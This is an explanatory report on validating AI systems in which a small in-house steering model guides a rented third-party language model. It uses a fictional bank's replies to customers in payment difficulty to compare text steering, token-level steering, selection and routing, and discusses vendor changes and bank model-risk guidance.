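# Validating AI systems in which a small in-house model steers a large third-party model

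## The two models and who controls each

Many companies rent a large language model instead of building one. They send requests to a vendor through an API (an interface that lets one firm's software call another's) and get text back. They never hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes. Such a company can still train its own small model and place it in front of the rented one, so that the small model's output shapes what the large one writes.

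The base model is the large one that the vendor supplies. The steering model is the small one that the company trains and runs. The combination is the two working together, along with the prompts and settings that join them. Research papers also call the small model an advisor or a guide, and the large one an executor, a core or a student. Customers use only the combination. Yet the vendor has never seen the steering model, and the company cannot look inside the base model, so neither can vouch for the combination from what it already knows.

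### One customer message

As an example, a fictional bank uses a combination to draft replies to customers in payment difficulty. Its steering model has 7 billion parameters (another name for weights), which is small by current standards; *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training advisors of that size on a single server with eight graphics processors. Real banks already use AI for similar work. *AI cuts Absa's debt review turnaround* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Absa, a South African bank, cut the time it takes to handle debt review applications, which come from customers in financial distress, from four days to one. *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank has added generative AI to the assistant that works alongside its customer service staff.

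A customer of the fictional bank writes that her work hours have gone down and she cannot make the $420 loan payment due on the 28th. She asks whether she can pay half for a few months and says she does not want calls at work.

The bank's software first looks up her account. She has a personal loan with no missed payments so far, and she qualifies for a plan that halves her payments for three months. Interest keeps building during the plan, and the bank reports the plan to credit bureaus. The steering model reads her message and this record, then writes a few lines of advice: offer the three-month plan at $210, state that interest continues, mention the credit reporting, and reply only in writing.

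Next the software fills in a prompt template, which sets out the bank's tone and rules and has gaps for the customer's message, the account record and the advice. The filled template goes to the vendor with a few settings, such as which version of the base model to use and how long the reply may be. The vendor's router assigns the request to a machine, and its safety classifiers screen the request for content the vendor prohibits. The base model then computes probabilities for each word of the draft, and sampling software uses them to choose the word. The draft returns to the bank, where an employee on the hardship team reads it, corrects it if necessary and sends it.

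The advice in this example is ordinary text, and the base model may not follow it. The sentence about interest therefore reaches the customer only if the steering model includes it, the template keeps it intact, the base model repeats it correctly and the employee leaves it in. Other steering methods act directly on the base model's word probabilities, which requires more access than many vendors give.

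### Who can change what

The bank and the vendor each control some of the parts that produce the reply, and on the settings their control overlaps.

| Part | Who can change it | What a change could do to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Steering model's weights | Bank | The same message leads to different advice |
| Prompt template | Bank | The base model gives the advice more or less weight |
| Settings | Bank, within what the vendor offers | Drafts become longer, shorter or more variable |
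| Test messages and approved answers | Bank | No direct effect, but the bank's measure of a good reply moves |
| Base model's weights | Vendor | The same advice leads to different wording, or the draft departs from it |
| Routing and sampling software | Vendor | Drafts shift although the model's name stays the same |
| Safety classifiers | Vendor | A distressed message that used to get a draft now gets a refusal |
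| Retirement date | Vendor | Requests fail until the bank moves to another base model |

Papers on steering usually describe the base model as frozen. In *AdviSD*, for instance, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) train 8-billion-parameter advisors for frozen Gemini and Claude models. "Frozen" means only that the institution using the base model does not train or alter it; the vendor can still do both.

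Vendors offer some stability through pinned versions, which are named versions that the vendor says it will keep serving unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a Claude model's name stay fixed for as long as that name exists, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It names such an update as the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Some older Claude models also have a shorter alias that points to the most recent snapshot, so a bank that uses the alias has not pinned a version.

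Anthropic calls the resulting differences minor and occasional, but they can be larger when something goes wrong. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of degraded and inconsistent answers, which Anthropic traced to three separate infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025). A bank using Claude at the time would have seen its drafts get worse with no new model version to explain it.

The bank controls the settings only as long as the vendor keeps offering them. Temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of each word is, and a bank might set it low to make drafts more repeatable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the October 2026 version of its API and suggests that developers guide the model through the prompt instead. Templates and test data are safer if the bank keeps them on its own machines. OpenAI set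 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts and its evaluation dashboard, and customers who kept their material there had to move it.

The vendor's most drastic power is to retire the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave users of GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A bank that buys through a cloud company may face a different timetable, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate.

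### Why institutions choose this design

Teams mostly choose steering because they cannot train the base model. When they can, training it directly works better. Asawa and colleagues compared the two methods on translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a small open model in place of the base model. On a measure of overlap with a reference translation, the open model scored 31.2 by itself, 39.0 with a steering model, and 42.4 after direct training. Steering therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, which is a good result for a method that leaves the base model unchanged.

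Customers used to have a middle option, in which the vendor fine-tuned its model (trained it further) on their examples and hosted the result. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this. Since May 2026 it has not accepted organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new training jobs. A fine-tuned model also becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires its base model. A steering model is a file that the bank owns and keeps, but the bank still has to test whether it helps the next base model.

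Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, adds two reasons to leave the large model unchanged even when the institution could alter it. Many teams may share the model, so no single team can retrain it for its own purposes, or re-validating it after every change may take a lot of work. The second reason may be weak for a bank, because leaving the base model alone saves little validation work if a new steering model changes what customers read.

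*ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the recurring price of running a rented model often exceeds the one-time price of training a small one, and reports savings of up to 22.4% in running costs on mathematics and coding tasks. Koyluoglu's test is closer to banking. An 8-billion-parameter advisor steered a financial research agent built by the company Samaya AI, and the share of answers that met the benchmark's standard rose from 52.9% to 56.6% on 220 expert-written queries. The agent's own high-effort mode reached 56.0% without an advisor, but the steered version was 37% cheaper per query. A 0.6-point lead over the high-effort mode on 220 queries is too small to count as better quality, so the saving is the more solid result, though it applies only in comparison with that mode. A bank that adds a steering model to a base model it already runs in the ordinary way adds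 a step and some cost.

Data protection is the weakest of the usual reasons for using an in-house steering model, at least when it steers by text. The steering model, its weights and the bank's graded examples stay in-house, but the base model has to read the customer's message to answer it. Training can also send data out. In the method of Asawa and colleagues, the steering model proposes advice, the base model answers with that advice in its prompt, and the steering model is trained to give advice that leads to higher-scoring answers. With 200 examples, 20 passes through them and 8 attempts each time, training takes 32,000 calls to the base model. Asawa and colleagues reduced the cost by training against a cheaper model and then using the advisor with an expensive one. A bank could similarly train against an open model on its own servers, which would keep its training messages in-house,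 but live messages would still go to the vendor. The bank could remove names and account numbers first, though that step would add another part to the combination that can fail.

### Terms from bank supervision

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, separates those two causes. A draft that tells the customer her interest will stop is wrong. If the bank trained its steering model on personal loans and then lets mortgage staff use it, the harm can come from a system that works as its builders intended. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text, refers only to adverse financial consequences. The older,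 wider meaning suits this example better, since much of the harm from a bad reply falls on a customer who is already short of money.

In validation, people able to challenge the developers assess whether a model works for its intended use and where it fails. Under the 2011 guidance, these people should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. At the fictional bank, this rules out the data scientists who trained the steering model and the hardship team, which has a stake because it wants its backlog to shrink.

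Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing is difficult to secure when another company owns the base model. The bank's validators can insist on a new template or more training for the steering model, but they cannot make the vendor retrain the base model. They can only limit what the bank uses the base model for, or get the bank to stop using it.

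Change management is the set of rules on who may change a system, who reviews each change before it takes effect and what record is kept. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, describes it as best practice to document every change and submit it for independent review, partly because a modest change in assumptions can hide trading losses. The bank can apply such rules to its steering model and its templates, but not to the vendor's router.

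Accountability means an identifiable person answers for how a model performs and how the bank uses it. The 2011 guidance gives this role to a "model owner" and places responsibility for the risk mainly with the business unit whose strategy depends on the model. For the payment replies, the model owner would normally be someone in the lending business, even though the vendor does most of the computation.

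Banking is a good source of methods because its supervisors have been writing about bought models for a quarter of a century. The OCC's 2000 bulletin called it a misconception that a vendor's model needs no checking because it has "met the market test", and added that banks which did check often found material errors. In 2011 the supervisors told banks to validate their own use of vendor products, and to document and justify any customisation. Bought AI is also common in finance. A third of the AI uses that British financial firms reported were third-party implementations, according to the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

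None of this guidance fits the example exactly. The 2011 definition of a model covered only methods with quantitative output, and a letter to a customer is not quantitative. The 2026 text excludes generative AI. The fictional bank can use the supervisors' methods, but it cannot treat them as rules for its case.

Suppose that, some months after launch, a draft wrongly tells a customer that interest stops during the payment plan. The employee misses the mistake and the customer relies on it. The steering model may have left the point out, or the base model may have contradicted correct advice after the vendor changed something the week before. The bank then has to work out what it should have tested before launch, what it should have tested again after a change on either side, and who answers to the customer.

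## How a small model steers a large one

The fictional bank's steering model writes advice, and the base model reads it along with the customer's message. This is the easiest way to connect two models, because the bank only has to send and receive text. With deeper access, the bank could use the small model to shift the base model's probabilities for each next word. Or it could use the small model only before or after a large model writes, to choose which large model gets the request, pick among finished drafts, or edit them.

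| Route | What the small model takes in | What it produces | Access the bank needs | What a validator can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text steering | The message and account record, sometimes a first draft | Advice in words | Ordinary text requests | The advice, the full prompt and the draft |
| Token-level steering | The message and the reply so far, again at every token | A score adjustment for each possible next token | The base model's token scores at every step, and a way to continue from the chosen token | Scores before and after the adjustment, and the strength setting |
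| Selecting or rewriting | The message and one or more drafts | A choice, or an edited draft | Ordinary text requests, several per reply when selecting | Rejected drafts, or the edits |
| Routing | The message, or one part of a larger task | The name of a model or strategy | Ordinary text requests to every model on the list | The log of choices, and reruns with a different choice |

### Text steering

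A language model can respond differently to the same input. One customer message can therefore lead to several versions of the advice, and each version to several replies. Lingam and colleagues write the behaviour of the combination as a sum over everything the steering model might advise:

P(reply | message) = Σ P(advice | message) × P(reply | message, advice)

P(advice | message) is the chance that the steering model gives a particular piece of advice for a message. P(reply | message, advice) is the chance that the base model writes a particular reply, given the message and that advice. The sum runs over all possible advice.

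Suppose the customer must be told that interest continues during her payment plan, and the steering model includes this point in its advice 95% of the time. The base model states the point correctly in 98% of drafts when the advice includes it, and in 60% when it has only the account record to go on. The chance of a correct draft is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 96.1%. About half of the 3.9% of drafts that are wrong come from good advice that the base model failed to carry out, and the other half come from missing advice that it did not make up for. Lingam and colleagues call the chance that the base model carries out good advice executability. The bank can measure the 95% on its own servers, but to measure the 98% and the 60% it must send prompts to the vendor and grade the responses.

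#### Training on the final reply

A bank is unlikely to have examples of perfect advice for the steering model to imitate. It can more easily judge replies, which is all that the Advisor Models method of Asawa and colleagues requires. In this method, a form of reinforcement learning, the steering model tries several pieces of advice on each training message, and a scoring rule grades the answer the base model gives with each one. Training then makes the steering model more likely to give the advice that led to better answers.

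The score is a noisy measure of the advice's quality, because the large model can by chance give a poor answer even when the advice is good. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging the scores of several answers to each piece of advice, but found that too expensive. The steering model also learns whatever the scoring rule rewards. If the bank's rule favours short, warm replies and has no item for interest, training may teach the steering model to leave out the sentence about interest.

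In the basic two-step version, the steering model advises and the base model answers. In the three-step version, the base model makes a first attempt, the steering model comments on it, and the base model revises it. Asawa and colleagues found that the three-step version worked better on complex tasks, since commenting on an attempt is easier than advising without one. However, it doubles the calls to the base model.

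For agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, they used a multi-turn version in which the steering model sees what has happened so far and advises again. In their coding test, it did this after every five actions. They also tried letting the base model decide when to request advice, but it rarely did. In *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), the small model has a larger role in multi-turn work. It breaks a long task into intermediate steps and guides the large model through them.

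#### What the trained advisors achieved

Asawa and colleagues tested the method on three specialised tasks. These are the results with the base models they used in training, all of them cheap models from 2024 or 2025:

| Task and measure | Base model | Base model alone | With untrained steering model | With trained steering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
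| Translation from Kalamang, overlap with a reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software issues, % resolved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Software issues, average steps taken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The tax result is the closest to a bank's work, since the model had to apply long written rules to a person's circumstances. But the test had only 25 cases, all from the benchmark's easiest level, so the 12-point gain is three more correct returns. An untrained steering model lowered the score to 52.0%, a drop of about the same size. In the three-step version used for this task, the base model first made its own attempt, and poor comments then led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

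The translation gain is more convincing. It closes most of the gap to a human expert's score of 51.6, while GEPA, a leading method that automatically searches for one good fixed prompt, scored 33.0, which was no improvement. In the coding test, the trained steering model cut the number of steps by about a quarter without lowering the share of issues resolved, though all 49 test issues came from one software library.

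Asawa and colleagues tested personalisation on invented users with hidden preferences, such as one who wants ten-word reviews and another who wants a thousand words. They gave the steering model the users' names, a hint about what to consider, such as the length of the review, and a score for each result. It scored close to the maximum on all three tasks, with 0.94 out of 1 on review length, 99.6% on reading level, and 0.948 out of 1 on the style of worked maths solutions. Without the hint, it reached the same score on review length but needed 20 passes through the training examples instead of five. With 100 users instead of five, the length score was 0.85. GPT-4o mini alone scored 0.62, and a prompt that listed everyone's preferences raised that only to 0.63. Review length is unusually easy to learn from a score because a program can measure it exactly. Whether a letter treats a customer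 in difficulty fairly is much harder to score, so a bank should expect slower and less complete learning there.

Asawa and colleagues also checked whether specialised steering had damaged general ability. They tested the combinations trained on review length and on maths teaching style on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Accuracy was essentially the same as for GPT-4o mini alone. This is reassuring, but it is one benchmark in one subject, and the teaching-style combination had trained on problems from the same set. Although the base model forgets nothing when its weights are left unchanged, the combination can still perform worse than the base model alone, as happened with the untrained advisor on the tax task.

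When Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor specifically to raise the score on MATH-500, the score did not improve significantly. They concluded that the small model could not supply any useful knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked. A bank's steering model is more useful when it supplies information missing from the vendor's training data, such as the bank's own hardship rules.

#### Reading the advice

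The main attraction of text steering is that a validator can read every piece of advice and sometimes learn from it. For example, the coding advisor wrote a long plan with a speculative fix before training, but after training it told the agent to run one search command and see where the faulty property was defined.

But readable advice can still be wrong. Before it was trained, the advisor said that a user named Matei liked detailed analysis and recommended a review of 500 to 600 words. Matei's hidden preference was for ten words. A reader could not detect this mistake from the wording alone, so a validator at the bank would need to check the advice against the account record and the hardship rules to catch a similar one.

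A steering model is easier to check when its advice comes from fixed lists. Koyluoglu's advisor fills in a form by choosing from listed values instead of writing free text. For the financial research agent, the lists included 103 directives, for example to cover every company named in the question. A validator can review all 103 before launch and afterwards count how often each one appears. The directives also improved the agent's answers. On separate validation questions, it met 69.3% of the essential grading criteria with full advice, 62.6% with the directives removed from the advice, and 63.0% with no advice. The drawback is that the steering model cannot raise a point that isn't on its lists.

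Koyluoglu trains this advisor by imitation instead of by scoring its trial outputs. The base model first attempts each training question under several strategies. A stronger model looks at the graded attempts and fills in the form with the advice that would have helped. The small model learns to produce the same form from the question alone. Because the stronger model has seen the correct answers, it could include them in the advice. Restricting it to general directives prevents that.

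One of Koyluoglu's other tests suggests that validators should ask for a comparison between the steering model and simple software that adds the relevant facts to the prompt. In a simulated online shop, a small shopping agent often bought the right product in the wrong size or colour. Telling it to click every required option did not help, but naming the exact button, such as "x-large", did. The size was already in the customer's instruction, where a simple text-matching rule could find it. Naming the options alone raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and the rest of the learned advice raised it to 23.2%, so most of the gain was available without a trained model. For the bank's payment plans, ordinary software could similarly copy "$210 for three months, interest continues" from the account record into the prompt. The bank's steering model should have to beat that version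 as well as the base model alone.

#### Writing one prompt in advance

The small model can run once instead of for every customer. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten graded attempts by a base model and write a single prompt that corrects the failures it finds. The base model then uses that prompt for every question. On a set of puzzles, the base model scored 51.6% with the small model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. But on a planning test, it scored 46.6% with the small model's prompts and 58.1% with Claude Opus 5's.

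Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small Gemini model to write prompts for a larger one, using written critiques of earlier failures along with the scores. Accuracy on a logic task rose from 52.5% to 90.1%, compared with 67.5% for GEPA. Success on a test of tool use rose from 74% to 91%. On a task about ambiguous sentences, the lead over GEPA was only 1.5 points and could easily have been chance. Each reasoning test set had fewer than 50 questions.

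One fixed prompt is much simpler to validate than new advice for each message. The bank's validators can read the whole prompt before any customer receives a reply, and the term P(advice | message) drops out of the formula because the advice no longer varies. These good results for fixed prompts seem to conflict with those of Asawa and colleagues, where GEPA's fixed prompts helped little. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A single prompt can describe a general method for solving puzzles, but it can't easily cover the separate preferences of 100 users. If the bank's hardship replies all follow the same few rules, a fixed prompt may be enough.

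### Token-level steering

At each step of a reply, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Token-level steering changes the scores before that conversion. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced the version known as proxy tuning, which builds on an earlier formula for combining models:

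adjusted score = large model's score + strength × (tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score)

The method uses two copies of a small model, one that the bank has trained on its own examples and one from before that training. For each word, it subtracts the earlier copy's score from the trained copy's score to isolate what the training changed, then adds the difference to the large model's score. If both copies rate a word equally, the large model's score stays the same. The large model thus gets the effect of the training without most of the small model's general weaknesses.

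Suppose the next word in an internal recommendation on a payment plan must be either "approve" or "refer" (send the case to a specialist). The large model scores "approve" at 2.0 and "refer" at 1.0. The bank's training lowered the small model's score for "approve" by 0.5 and raised its score for "refer" by 1.0.

| Strength | Score for "approve" | Score for "refer" | Chance of "refer" |
|---|---|---|---|
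| 0 (no steering) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

To get the probabilities, the software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Without steering, "refer" gets e¹ / (e² + e¹), which is 2.72 / 10.11, or 27%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, and each unit of strength moves that gap by 1.5 in favour of "refer". The two words are equally likely at a strength of two thirds. A member of staff who changed the strength from 0.5 to 1 would raise "refer" from 44% to 62%, reversing the usual recommendation without changing any model's weights. The strength setting therefore needs the same change control as the steering model.

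Stronger steering can also make answers less informative. When Liu and colleagues increased the strength on a test of misleading questions, the answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at a strength of 0.4. They suggest that the base model may have more often declined to answer beyond that point. Similarly, the bank's steering model could reduce wrong statements about interest by making the drafts vaguer.

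#### How much it achieves

In the original experiments, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Averaged over five measures, steering closed 88% of the gap between the raw large model and the chat version that its developer had trained directly. In arithmetic, it closed only about half of the gap, raising accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the directly trained model.

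More recent work applies steering to reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer a 32-billion-parameter model that had not learned to reason at length. The large model's average over six tests in maths, science and coding rose from 35.0 to 42.5. A directly trained model of the same size averaged 60.2, so steering achieved about 30% of the gain from direct training. On one maths competition, the large model's score rose from 8.3% to 19.2%, but the small model scored 18.8% by itself. A validator should always ask for the small model's own score, because a combination that only matches it gains nothing from the large model.

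#### Scores and vocabularies

To apply the formula in full, the bank needs the base model's score for every token at every step, and it needs the base model to continue the reply from the token the bank chose. Liu and colleagues had neither when they tested GPT-3.5, a closed model. Its API returned scores for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply. They used multiple-choice questions instead, where the answer is a single letter, and raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. A bank cannot draft customer letters this way, so if its vendor offers no more than this, token-level steering is realistic only with an open-weight model, run by the bank or by a host that exposes the scores.

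The models must also divide text in compatible ways. If one vocabulary treats "refer" as a single token and the other splits it into "re" and "fer", there is no matching score to add. Zhang and colleagues got around this by pairing each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, which they only had to do once for each pair of models. The largest improvement on a maths test was 25.9 points.

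Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid matching tokens by converting the models' predictions to single bytes, each roughly one letter of English. This makes text generation slower. They used a pair of 1-billion-parameter models to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a different vocabulary. On school maths problems, the large model's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, above the small tuned model's 51.9%. On a test of following general instructions, however, the steered model scored 33.5, the same as the small tuned model.

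Many of these large gains were measured on raw base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The unsteered Llama 3.1 model scored below 1 on the instruction test. A commercial model already has such training, so the bank should expect smaller gains.

*CoSteer* (2026) gives a better idea of what to expect, because it steers models already trained to follow instructions. It also uses the formula for a different purpose, to keep personal information away from the cloud. The small model runs on the user's device, once with the private information and once without, and the difference between its two sets of scores steers the cloud model. With this method, the bank would never send the account record to the vendor.

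The results are mixed. When a 7-billion-parameter model steered a 32-billion-parameter one, an automated grader's score for personalised writing rose from 8.12 to 8.78, but the small model scored 8.62 alone with the private information. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama steered an 8-billion-parameter one, the overall score fell from 7.69 to 7.29. The method also needs a network exchange for each token, and it still sends the chosen tokens to the cloud, so the vendor sees any private details in the reply, such as a payment of $210.

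#### How often to step in

The small model may not need to steer every token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, found the best balance of quality and efficiency when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, at points where the reply could go in different directions. In *To Intervene or Not* (2026), the small model takes over only where the base model's most likely token has a probability below a set threshold. Performance in that study depended heavily on which small model did the guiding, and some pairs did worse than the base model alone, even though the small model steered only some of the tokens.

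This method gives a validator more data than text steering does, but less explanation. A validator can record the scores at every token, list the places where steering changed the leading word, and rerun the reply with the steering strength set to zero. Liu and colleagues did a similar analysis for arithmetic and found that steering raised the probability of the chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where it gives the result. They took this as a sign that steering helps more with reasoning than with facts. Such patterns are useful, but the log contains no written reason why a particular customer got "refer".

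### Selecting, rewriting and routing

A small model can also judge the large model's output without changing its scores or prompt. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a selector with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a much larger model proposes. They found that the selector was close to a coin toss on most tokens. Their method relies on it only when it is confident and the token is uncommon, which skips about half of the interventions.

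Zhu and colleagues report that this raised "safety preference" by up to 15.6%. That figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons won minus the share lost against a selector that steps in at every token, for one base model on one set of safety questions. It combines a 36.2-point advantage in helpfulness with a 5.5-point disadvantage in harmlessness. On another set of safety questions, the same base model's disadvantage in harmlessness was 11.6 points. Stepping in less often made the answers more useful but, for this model, somewhat less safe, which a bank could not tell from the headline figure alone.

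*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines token-level steering with a choice between whole drafts. A 3-billion-parameter model with safety training helps choose the opening tokens of three drafts, the larger model finishes each draft alone, and a judge picks one. The larger models include one specialised in finance. For most of them, the small model's influence ends after six tokens, but one maths model needed 20. With only six, it would begin with a refusal and then comply, so a validator who read only the first line of its replies would have passed them.

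The simplest form of selection requires no token scores. The bank asks the vendor for four drafts, and the bank's small model picks the best. If each draft had a 20% chance of omitting the interest sentence, and the omissions were independent, all four would omit it only 0.16% of the time. But the omissions are unlikely to be independent, because the drafts come from the same base model and prompt. A misleading line in the template would affect all four. The small model also has to recognise the right draft, and the bank pays for three that it throws away. However, this method lets validators grade the rejected drafts and count how often the small model turned down a better one.

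In rewriting, the small model edits the large model's draft, and the edited version goes to the employee. The bank then controls the last automated step and can compare the text before and after each edit. But the small model is the weaker writer, and its edits may spoil a correct draft. The tax test produced harmful revisions, although there the base model made them itself, after reading an untrained advisor's comments. The bank's validators should count the correct drafts that the small model damaged separately from the faulty ones that it repaired, because the repairs can offset the damage in an average.

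With routing, the small model makes its decision before the writing starts. It might send a change of address to a cheap model and a message about missed payments to a stronger one, or split a complaint into parts and send each to a different model. Koyluoglu's form contains a related router, a field that picks one of several strategies for the same base model. In the simulated shop, advisors that only picked a strategy gained at most 3.65 points out of 100, while the full advice gained 8.73, so the agent benefited more from the details than from the choice of strategy.

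Koyluoglu's test on database queries shows how easily one can overestimate a router. The base model answered each question with each of nine strategies. Picking the best recorded result for each question, with the correct answers known, would have raised accuracy by 20.1 points. When Koyluoglu reran the winning strategies, they added only 11.3 points, so almost half of the apparent gain was luck. The trained advisor, which had to choose without seeing any results, added 3.1 points. If a supplier quotes the gain from perfect routing, the bank should also ask for the gain when the winning strategies are rerun and the gain from the router it would actually use.

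A log of routing decisions is short and easy to check, and validators can send a sample of messages by the other route and compare the replies. But routing also gives them more to test, because a bank that routes between two base models has to validate the small model in combination with each. If a message from a customer in financial difficulty goes to the wrong base model, the customer may get a fluent reply from a model that nobody tested on hardship cases.

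## Why two sound models can make an unsound combination

A bank could approve the two models separately without testing the replies customers actually get, which the base model writes after reading the steering model's advice. It would grade the base model's replies to some test messages sent without advice, and its hardship specialists would check a sample of the steering model's advice against the bank's rules.

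Suppose the steering model has learned the hardship team's shorthand. It writes "HP3, int accrues, no tel", meaning a three-month half-payment plan with continued interest and no phone calls. The specialists understand this and approve it. The base model has never seen the code "HP3". Without advice, it would have worked from the account record and usually described the plan correctly. But the bank's template gives the advice priority over the record, so the base model guesses what the code means, and some of its guesses are wrong.

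### Advice that the base model cannot carry out

Lingam and colleagues average executability, the chance that the base model carries out the advice it is given, over everything the steering model might write for a message:

executability = Σ P(advice | message) × P(success | message, advice)

A steering model might express the same message in plain words half the time and in shorthand the other half. If the base model succeeds with 98% of the plain advice and 60% of the shorthand, executability for that message is 79%.

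Lingam and colleagues wanted to know how far a cheap base model with a steering model can fall short of a stronger, more expensive model. They divide the combination's replies into successes and failures, and assume that the successes look just like the stronger model's replies. The combination then differs from the stronger model only when it fails to carry out the advice. This gives an upper limit on the shortfall:

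stronger model's score − combination's score ≤ 2 × H × R × average of (1 − executability)

H is the number of steps in the task and R is the highest score for each step. The average covers the situations the stronger model would encounter. For a single reply that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, H and R are both 1. With an executability of 90%, the combination can then be at most 20 percentage points worse than the stronger model. At 50% or below, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

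The limit is loose for single replies. If the stronger model is right 95% of the time and the combination matches it in 90% of cases, the combination is right at least 85.5% of the time, so the shortfall is at most 9.5 points. The formula is more useful for showing what to improve, because better advice doesn't close the gap unless the base model can carry it out.

The main weakness is the assumption that successful execution matches the stronger model's behaviour. For example, the steering model might wrongly advise that interest stops during the payment plan, and the base model might repeat this exactly. If success means following the advice, executability is 100% and the formula predicts no shortfall, even though the customer is told something false.

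The bank could instead count a success only when the final reply is correct, as Lingam and colleagues did in their experiments. That avoids the problem, but executability is then the combination's accuracy, which the bank can measure only by running the two models together. On either definition, a high average could also hide a low value for one kind of message.

### One pair of models, four results

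Experiments by Lingam and colleagues show how little we can learn about a combination from its models' separate scores. They used steering models with 1.7 billion parameters and two Claude base models from 2024. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and two programming tests, KodCode and HumanEval. The steering models for both programming tests were trained only on KodCode problems.

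| Set-up, % correct | GSM8K (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | KodCode (Claude 3 Haiku) | HumanEval (Claude 3 Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| Untrained steering model alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Base model with three worked examples | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| Combination, untrained steering model | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Combination, supervised training | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
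| Combination, advisor-style training | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
| Combination, ExecTune training | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, for comparison | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

On GSM8K, the four combinations used the same base model and started from the same small model, but their scores differed by 20 points. With an untrained steering model, the combination did no better than the small model alone. With ExecTune training, it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. Nobody could have predicted either result from the two models' own scores of 70.89% and 73.39%. The win over Sonnet also shows that the formula's assumption is a simplification, because a combination whose successes only matched Sonnet's replies could not have outscored Sonnet.

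The three trained versions differ in what their training rewarded. In supervised training, a stronger model proposes a strategy for each problem and the base model tries it. The small model then learns to imitate the strategies that led to a correct answer. Advisor-style training, the method of Asawa and colleagues, rewards advice according to the final answer.

ExecTune starts with the supervised stage, then adds reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward. Advice in the wrong format gets no reward, even if the base model answers correctly. A judge model adds reward for useful advice that doesn't give away the answer. The reward also includes a penalty whenever the base model does worse with the advice than without it, which directly discourages the kind of harm that approving each model separately misses.

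The programming results show a further risk, which is that an advantage on one test may not carry over to another. Advisor-style training beat supervised training by 2.56 points on KodCode, the test the model had trained for, but lost by 4.27 points on HumanEval. The three worked examples from the KodCode training problems likewise raised the base model's score by 6.56 points on KodCode and lowered it by 4.50 on HumanEval. A bank that tested only on messages like its training data would have chosen the advisor-style version and missed its weaker performance elsewhere.

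These differences are small, though, and could be due to chance. The advisor-style version was ahead by about five of roughly 200 problems on KodCode and behind by seven of 164 on HumanEval. ExecTune had the best score on both tests, so better results on the trained-for task don't have to mean worse results on other tasks.

Reading the advice would not have shown which version was best. Lingam and colleagues print the advice from all four steering models for one programming problem, checking whether every book on a wish list is on a shelf. The untrained model wrote two plain sentences, while the ExecTune model wrote five numbered points and a hint. Lingam and colleagues consider the ExecTune advice the most executable, but all four models describe a correct method, and a reviewer would probably have approved every one.

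### An average that hides the hardship cases

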